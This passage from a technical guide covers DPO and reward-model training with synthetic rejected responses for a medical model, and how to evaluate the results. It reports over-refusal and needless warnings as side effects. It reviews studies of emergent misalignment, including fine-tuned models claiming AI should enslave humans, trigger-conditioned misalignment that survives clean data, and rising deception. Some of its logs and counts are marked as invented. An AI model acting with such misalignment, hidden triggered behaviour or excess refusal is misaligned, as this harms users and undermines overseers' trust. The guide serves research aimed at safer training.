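| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Training discourages this outcome if it raises the loss. Two of the modified losses still fall when it occurs, so adding a term helps only if its weight is large enough.

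**An added SFT term.** This loss adds $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the DPO loss. When the term is summed over the response's tokens, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability is multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is 20 times the DPO part at the start, and the ratio grows as the margin $m$ grows. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over a small dataset. The SFT term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference. Wen and colleagues divide the term by the length of the response, which makes it much weaker, as the table shows.

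SFT can also make text more likely when nobody intended to reinforce it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that tracked small models through SFT, found that responses similar to the target became more likely at first. Near-miss negatives closely resemble the target, so they may become more likely too. The models also grew steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, which is a particular concern when hundreds of questions are about similar drugs. In the refusal experiment, however, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering by CHES raised refusals more.

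**DPO-Positive.** This method subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than at the start:

$$m - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response, −0.5 in the example. The penalty adds another setting to tune, and it disappears once the chosen response is back at its original probability. The loss is then the ordinary DPO loss, which the model can still reduce just by making the rejected response less likely. In a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues, responses outside the dataset gained probability under both DPO and DPO-Positive.

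**A limit on the rejected term.** Bounded DPO replaces the probability of the rejected response in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss only a little. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, the chosen response therefore keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its probability could at worst halve, rather than fall by a factor of 148.

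In exchange, the method pushes less against the rejected response. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the push starts at half strength relative to the chosen side, and it falls to about 9% once the rejected response has become ten times less likely. That is enough for a caricature but perhaps not for a dangerous error that the model makes often. For such errors, the developer can raise $\lambda$ towards 1, where the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

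Cho and colleagues compared the methods on instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus SFT | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first each time, but by small margins. The researchers ran each setting only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Neither test measures whether training removed a specific error.

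Since the worst displacement often comes late in training, the developer can save several versions along the way and keep the one that does best on held-out questions. This method, called early stopping, needs no new loss function, but someone has to test every saved version. It may also leave a rare error only partly corrected, because few pairs cover it.

Sampling new rejected responses from the current model after each round keeps the pairs on-policy and avoids training the model against text it no longer writes. Each round requires new checks, which take expert time. Pan and colleagues cite reports that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance. On-policy pairs also do not prevent displacement, since training Llama 3 on pairs of its own replies made it refuse less. The two responses in each pair still have to differ clearly in quality.

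Other remedies change parts of training other than the loss. One runs SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected text is no longer improbable. This is hard to justify in medicine, because it briefly trains the model to give dangerous advice. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser. It traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and counters it with a method that favours weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

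The easiest precautions for a first run are a low learning rate, a single pass over the data and several saved checkpoints. If the probability of the chosen responses still falls and the answers get worse, the simplest change to try is adding a small SFT term to the loss.

### Reading the training log

Many training charts show only the loss, the margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly. All three can look excellent in a bad run. The log should also include:

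- The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, on training pairs and held-out pairs.
- The distance from the reference model, measured as KL divergence on the model's own samples.
- The combined probability of the two responses, $\log(\pi_w + \pi_l)$, which Cho and colleagues use to detect probability moving to text outside the pairs.
- The log-probability of the model's own most likely answer. A rapid rise while both responses fall is a sign of squeezing.
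- A sample of new answers at each saved version, with their average length, the amount of repetition and the number of targeted errors.

An invented log for the run in the example could look like this:

| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Answers with the targeted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −60 | 0 | 0.693 | 12% |
| 50 | −38 | −70 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 7% |
| 100 | −41 | −88 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 5% |
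| 200 | −45 | −110 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 9% |

The model is probably best at update 100, although the log-probability of the chosen response has already dropped slightly below its starting value. After that, the loss continues to fall, but the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall together and the targeted error returns. The developer should stop training at update 100 and read the model's new answers to see what has replaced the chosen responses.

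The log-probabilities of both responses can also rise. If the chosen response's rises faster, the margin still grows, but the rejected response also becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that this matters most in safety training, where the aim is to make the bad response rarer. More updates may then reinforce the dangerous answer along with the good one.

Training logs are more useful for spotting a failing run than for predicting which dataset will work best. Cai and colleagues tracked margins and the probabilities of both responses, among other measures, but none consistently explained why smaller models had supplied the better rejected solutions. They could tell which solutions were better only by testing the finished models.

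### Training a reward model on the same pairs

A reward model is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the preferred and dispreferred responses. As in DPO, the weight on each pair shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. Once fluency or tone separates the easy pairs by a wide margin, the model learns little pharmacology from them.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can hide this if those pairs come from the same generator as the training pairs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs have a blatantly bad rejected response and 100 have a near miss. A reward model that ranks 99% of the easy pairs and 55% of the near misses correctly is 94.6% accurate overall. But during reinforcement learning it mostly has to compare plausible answers, and on those it does little better than guessing. Conventional reward models showed the same weakness on the well-written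 texts in *Beyond Correctness*.

Reinforcement learning then turns small errors in the scores into large changes in behaviour. As with DPO, the ideal result multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If a strange response is a million times less likely than an ordinary one under the reference model but scores 1.5 points higher, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its relative probability is multiplied by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. It ends up about three times as likely as the ordinary response, despite the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

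The pairs do not determine how high such text scores. Suppose every chosen reply contains one warning and every rejected reply contains none. A reward model that adds a point for each warning fits these pairs as well as one that checks for the right warning. Reinforcement learning against the first model can produce a reply with ten warnings, most of them irrelevant, that scores far above anything in the dataset. DPO extrapolated in much the same way in the experiment with bold headings.

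Synthetic negatives can still train a good judge, such as the one that Wang and colleagues trained on answers to altered questions, without human preference labels. These are its accuracies on the parts of RewardBench:

| Part of RewardBench | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Difficult chat | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 |

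Most of the gain came on difficult chat and safety. The judge scored 88.3 overall, compared with 85.6 for a judge trained in the same format on about 10,000 human annotations and 88.8 for a conventional reward model trained on those annotations. But on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons, its agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

The choice of prompts also mattered. In one round of training, bad answers to altered reasoning questions raised accuracy on difficult chat from 58.9 to 70.6, while the same method applied to programming questions lowered it to 55.9. Wang and colleagues measured how well the model judged fixed pairs of answers, which is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model being trained moves towards whatever scores well.

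Some synthetic pairs are designed to train the reward model to score answers on the features that make them good, rather than on features that merely accompany good answers. This requires two kinds of pair. In one, the editor changes something that affects quality, such as the drug warning, and keeps the style the same. In the other, style varies independently of quality, so the better answer is sometimes plain and sometimes elaborate.

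Bharadwaj and colleagues tested part of this idea with pairs designed to counter surface biases. The pairs helped overall but sometimes overcorrected. Correcting one feature can also shift the problem elsewhere, as happened with the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried. The evidence therefore supports using such pairs to reduce known shortcuts, but it does not show that they reduce shortcuts the developer has not thought of.

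A developer who takes this route can look for the remaining shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Experts regularly rate a sample of the highest-scoring new answers without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising while the experts' ratings stall or fall, the developer should stop. The answers the experts reject are natural failures, and pairing them with good answers to the same questions gives the reward model examples of the text it overrated. Limiting the range of the reward, as the developers of FLOORA did, also reduces the effect of any single mistaken score.

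## Testing the trained model

To find out whether it was the rejected responses that taught the model to avoid the intended errors, the developer has to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the same expert responses without the rejected ones. The training log does not show this, even when it looks normal.

### Four copies of one model

The developer takes the finished SFT model and trains four copies of it further, all on the same prompts and expert responses:

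| Copy | Further training | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | SFT | None |
| Written | DPO | Synthetic negatives |
| Natural | DPO | The model's own failures, once experts have confirmed them |
| Mixed | DPO | Half of each |

Comparing the written and natural copies shows whether the source of the failures matters. A gap between the written and SFT-only copies is harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of the synthetic negatives' content with the effect of switching to DPO. In the triage task of Savage and colleagues, the gain must have come from the switch or the extra tuning alone. A fifth copy, trained with DPO on a small model's answers as in the pilot, helps separate the two effects.

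Natural failures exist only for prompts that the model gets wrong. All the copies of the model should therefore train on only those prompts, so that their training data differs only in the rejected responses. This comparison leaves out very rare errors, which need a separate test that compares training with and without the written pairs.

An equal budget can mean equal passes over the expert responses or equal computing time. DPO takes longer per pass because it processes both responses and also uses the reference model. The SFT-only copy should get whichever budget gives it more training, so that extra training cannot explain better results from DPO. Repeating each run with two or three random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

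### Counting each kind of failure

The test questions should come from real users. Experts who don't know which copy wrote an answer mark it for every error on the list, and describe any other error they see. For the pharmacy model, the (invented) counts for 1,000 questions might be:

| Error | SFT only | Written | Natural | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a necessary warning (listed) | 80 | 30 | 52 | 33 |
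| Gives a wrong dose (listed) | 50 | 41 | 36 | 35 |
| Warns against a harmless combination (not listed) | 20 | 62 | 24 | 29 |
| Refers the patient elsewhere without answering (not listed) | 30 | 47 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | 143 | 130 |

The SFT-only and written copies made the same number of errors overall, but the synthetic negatives cut omitted warnings by 50 and added 42 needless ones. The model seems to have learned to warn more often without learning when a warning is needed. The mixed copy kept nearly all of the reduction in omitted warnings and few of the needless ones, so it is the best choice here.

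All the copies answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose both the SFT-only and written copies omitted the warning on 22 questions, only the SFT-only copy omitted it on 58, and only the written copy omitted it on 8. If the synthetic negatives had no effect, the 66 questions on which the copies differ should split about evenly. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 58 to 8 less than once in a billion times. For wrong doses, the split might be 22 to 13. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so that improvement may not be real.

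Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used McNemar's test to compare their small Brazilian-Portuguese model with four others, and applied a stricter threshold because they made several comparisons. Comparing three DPO copies with the SFT-only copy on four errors takes 12 tests, so under their method the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. They also enlarged their safety test from 16 prompts to 218, because 16 prompts are too few to distinguish even scores of 93.8% and 75%.

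The error rate also depends on which questions are counted. If only 200 of the 1,000 questions concern a harmless combination, 62 needless warnings mean that the written copy gets 31% of those 200 wrong. Rare, dangerous errors may not appear in 1,000 answers, so testing for them requires extra questions designed to provoke them. Those results need a separate table because such questions make the errors look more common than they would be in normal use.

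A program or a model judge can save experts some of the reading, but its scores need checking. In Menezes and colleagues' safety test, an automatic rule counted 6 of 218 replies as failures to refuse. The researchers read the six and found that four were refusals worded in unexpected ways and only one was a real safety failure. In another test, the judge model declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The average left those questions out, as it had in eight earlier reports without anyone noticing.

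Separate counts also reveal trade-offs between good qualities. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' replies to 600 questions, with a language model playing 50 patients as the judge. DPO on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety, while a version of DPO that balanced the two won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. A developer who measured only empathy would have picked the first model. The 47.8% win rate means that the judge found that model's replies safer than the alternative slightly less than half the time, not that half of them were unsafe.

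### Two measures that mislead

Accuracy on held-out synthetic pairs is easy to measure, but a model can rank two given texts correctly and still write neither. Menezes and colleagues used DPO to train their model to prefer refusals over its own harmful replies. The trained model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. When the model writes, it chooses its first word from its whole vocabulary, and if the usual opening of a harmful reply is still the most likely one, it does not begin a refusal. *MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar gap in a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, where DPO greatly widened the log-probability margin between correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. Both models are small, and better ranking may improve answers more readily in larger ones. As with reward models, testing on held-out pairs from the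 same generator as the training pairs can also fail to reveal a learned shortcut.

Scoring answers by their similarity to the expert's is also misleading because word overlap can rank a bad answer above a good one, as with the Socratic questions. For example, "You may take ibuprofen for your back pain" scores 0.75 on ROUGE-L against "Do not take ibuprofen for your back pain". Measures that compare meaning handle paraphrase better, but they can still rate two answers about the same drug and the same pain as similar when their advice conflicts.

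DPO also pushes the model towards the expert's phrasing, so similarity can rise even if the errors stay the same. *Empathy by Design* (2025), on dialogue in healthcare, reports that similarity in meaning to the reference responses rose from 0.793 to 0.834 after DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model may have given fewer dangerous answers, or just as many in a more suitable tone. The measures used for COPES have the same limitation.

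### When specialists and automatic scores disagree

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows how far expert opinion can differ from an automatic score. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on records from a Chinese hospital. The model had to explain its reasoning, then give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. After SFT, they continued training with either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward checked four of the final decisions but not the reasoning.

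Two specialists then reviewed 100 cases. For each case, each specialist picked the best of the SFT model's response, the GRPO model's response and the plan on the patient's chart, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on three decisions | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Initial diagnosis at least partly right | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Picked as best by the specialists | 51.2% | Not reviewed | 26.2% |
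| Responses with unsupported statements | 18.5% | Not reviewed | 15.0% |

The GRPO model had the best automatic scores overall, but the specialists picked the SFT model's response about twice as often as GRPO's. They picked the charted plan the remaining 22.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch an alignment paradox and suggest that rewarding only the final decisions did nothing to keep the model's reasoning coherent.

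The evidence for a paradox is weak in both the accuracy results and the specialists' judgements. GRPO's lead in average accuracy was less than half a point, and its largest gain over SFT on a single decision was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two specialists agreed only marginally. They gave the same score in 41% of ratings, and weighted kappa was 0.05, though the clustering of scores near the top of the scale lowers kappa. In direct comparisons, one specialist preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%.

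The specialists also rated the SFT model's treatment plans almost as feasible when the starting dose was wrong (an average of 4.19 out of 5) as when it was exactly right (4.23). Asking experts which answer they prefer therefore can't replace asking them to look for each error.

The study's DPO pairs drew on the SFT model's own outputs rather than synthetic negatives, and the specialists never reviewed the DPO model. The study is relevant here to how one should test a model and when to stop training. A second pass over the same pairs cut the DPO model's accuracy on the choice of treatment from 75% to 12%.

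### Changes nobody asked for

Excess caution is the most likely side effect when most of the rejected responses are too permissive. Menezes and colleagues measured it while training their model with SFT to refuse harmful requests, varying only the share of general examples in the data. The model refused 32.4% of legitimate requests with 10% general examples and 5.9% with 50%. The test had only 34 requests and the researchers ran each setting once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The equivalent precaution for preference pairs is to include some that penalise needless warnings, and the test should cover such cases too. The chosen responses can also make a model refuse too much, as Li and colleagues found with human-written refusals.

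A model can also learn to avoid a whole topic. If ibuprofen appears in most of the rejected responses and paracetamol in most of the chosen ones, the model may stop recommending ibuprofen. To check, the developer can ask about people for whom ibuprofen is suitable, such as a healthy adult with a sprained ankle, and compare how often each copy suggests it.

A developer can't detect lost variety from a single answer to each question. The developer should sample perhaps 20 answers to each of 100 questions before and after training, and count the different recommendations, explanations and openings each time. Some narrowing is welcome, since a question about dosage may have only one safe answer. In counselling, however, 20 nearly identical replies to the same question suggest that different people will also get the same reply.

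A shift towards common answers can also show up as uneven accuracy across categories. In the infertility study, GRPO raised the share of standard IVF cases that the model identified from 86.5% to 91.7%. For standard ICSI, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, the share fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. Some rarer categories improved, so the change was not just a shift towards the most frequent answer. An average across categories would have hidden the drop for standard ICSI.

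Training in one field can change behaviour elsewhere, for worse or for better. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests on one topic, and found that they also refused less on unrelated ones. Adding a small amount of SFT data from the affected areas largely restored the refusals. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour only in health conversations improved results on several safety tests outside health.

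### What happens when a model learns bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a striking example of this drift, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o with SFT on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave unprompted violent advice. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

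Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the flawed code itself.

Training on bad professional advice is at least as effective at causing misalignment as training on bad code. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect with wrong answers in health, law, education and several other fields. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern for anyone with a large collection of near-miss negatives.

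*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) directly compared training on insecure code with training on reckless medical advice. The code caused significant misalignment in 28% of runs, and the medical advice caused it in all 12 models tested. Stopping training early often avoided the problem with code, but with medical advice it worked only if the model also lost much of what it had learned. Part of the difference may come from the test, whose questions about harm and safety overlap with medicine.

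Newer models may be more resistant. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data and used matched harmless data as a control. The two most recent models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

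Their results also support measuring each type of failure separately. Many studies report a single rate from eight open-ended questions. On that measure, training on flawed mathematics answers had no visible effect (the rate averaged 0.00 across the models), but deception had risen by 31% of the gap between its original rate and the maximum. Among pairs of trained models with identical single rates, 68% differed on at least one behaviour by more than 20 percentage points of that gap.

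Researchers agree less on how easily the effect can be reversed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to realign a misaligned model with just 40 examples of good financial advice, and to make it resistant to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

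Mixing in ordinary data may only hide misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary chat, and five of six models trained on bad advice showed negligible misalignment. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that when every example of bad advice carried a trigger, such as a particular system prompt, adding clean data removed the misalignment only on prompts without the trigger. With the trigger, it stayed the same or became slightly stronger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes related experiments in which, after later training on harmless data, misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data. The developer should therefore ask the broad test questions twice, once plainly and once in the format of the training prompts.

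### If the labels are swapped or lost

The rejected responses from a medical project are in effect a dataset of bad medical advice. Preference training teaches the model to avoid this advice because it is labelled as rejected. Training will reward the bad advice if someone swaps the chosen and rejected columns, and the model will learn to imitate it if someone exports all the responses to an SFT dataset without their labels.

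*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls reversed labels ubiquitous in human feedback, and *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a widely used dataset in which the rejected response is clearly closer to what the user requested. Those are scattered annotator errors, whereas a programming mistake could reverse every label in a file.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs of medical advice, with the harmful answer marked as chosen in every pair. In one pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor must see her today, and the harmful one says a visit to the emergency department is usually unnecessary. The model went from never preferring harmful advice to preferring it in 87.6% of new pairs, most of them from other fields such as law and home safety. Its score on a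 general benchmark fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, so a routine check could easily have missed the change.

The language model was harder to corrupt. After DPO on the same reversed pairs, it gave the harmful response the higher average probability in 66.8% of new pairs, up from 24.8%. But it gave no misaligned answers in 800 replies to general questions. SFT on the harmful responses alone, which simulates losing the labels, led to misaligned answers in 1.2% to 8% of replies across the models and fields tested. These were short runs on 1,000 pairs, and more training might do more damage. The researchers did not use the corrupted reward model to train a language model.

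A few precautions make such accidents less likely:

1. Write the label into every record, in a field with an unmistakable name such as "rejected_harmful". Don't rely on the file name or the order of the columns.
2. Keep the rejected responses in a separate file with restricted access. Join them to the prompts only when a preference run starts, and have the SFT program refuse any record from that file.
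3. Just before training, have a judge compare a few hundred random pairs without seeing the labels. If it normally agrees with 95% of correct labels, its agreement will drop to about 86% when a tenth of the pairs are reversed, and to 5% when all of them are.
4. Add a unique string of characters to each record, so that developers can filter the text out if the file ever reaches the public web.

It may also help to store each rejected response with the instruction that produced it, such as "write an answer that omits the bleeding warning". In Betley and colleagues' control, an explicit request of this kind prevented broad misalignment. But the experiments with hidden triggers suggest the bad behaviour could still return in contexts that resemble the file.

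### Does training away from bad advice have broad effects?

All these experiments trained models towards bad text, whereas correctly labelled pairs train them away from it. Hardly anyone seems to have tested whether that is harmless or even beneficial. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained on its harmful pairs with the labels reversed, but not with the normal labels. Its control used two sound answers that differed mainly in politeness.

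The closest experiment is in Kolář's *Emergent Alignment* (2026). A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write insecure code through SFT. During training it also reviewed its own answers for ethical problems, and those it judged unethical became the rejected responses in a DPO loss with a tenth of the weight. The model learned the coding task just as well, but its final alignment score on general questions was 91 out of 100, versus 85 without the DPO loss. Using SFT alone to steer the model back, with no rejected responses, did not work.

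This is encouraging but only indirectly relevant. The rejected responses were the model's own natural failures. DPO was counteracting harmful training that ran at the same time, which a pharmacy developer would not be doing. The 6-point gap is also modest, since the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with. Preference training can also have the opposite of the intended effect, as when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals and made them refuse less.

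The developer already has most of what a direct test needs in the four copies. They can ask the SFT-only and written copies the same broad questions, score behaviours such as deception and dangerous advice separately, and see whether the synthetic negatives changed any of them.
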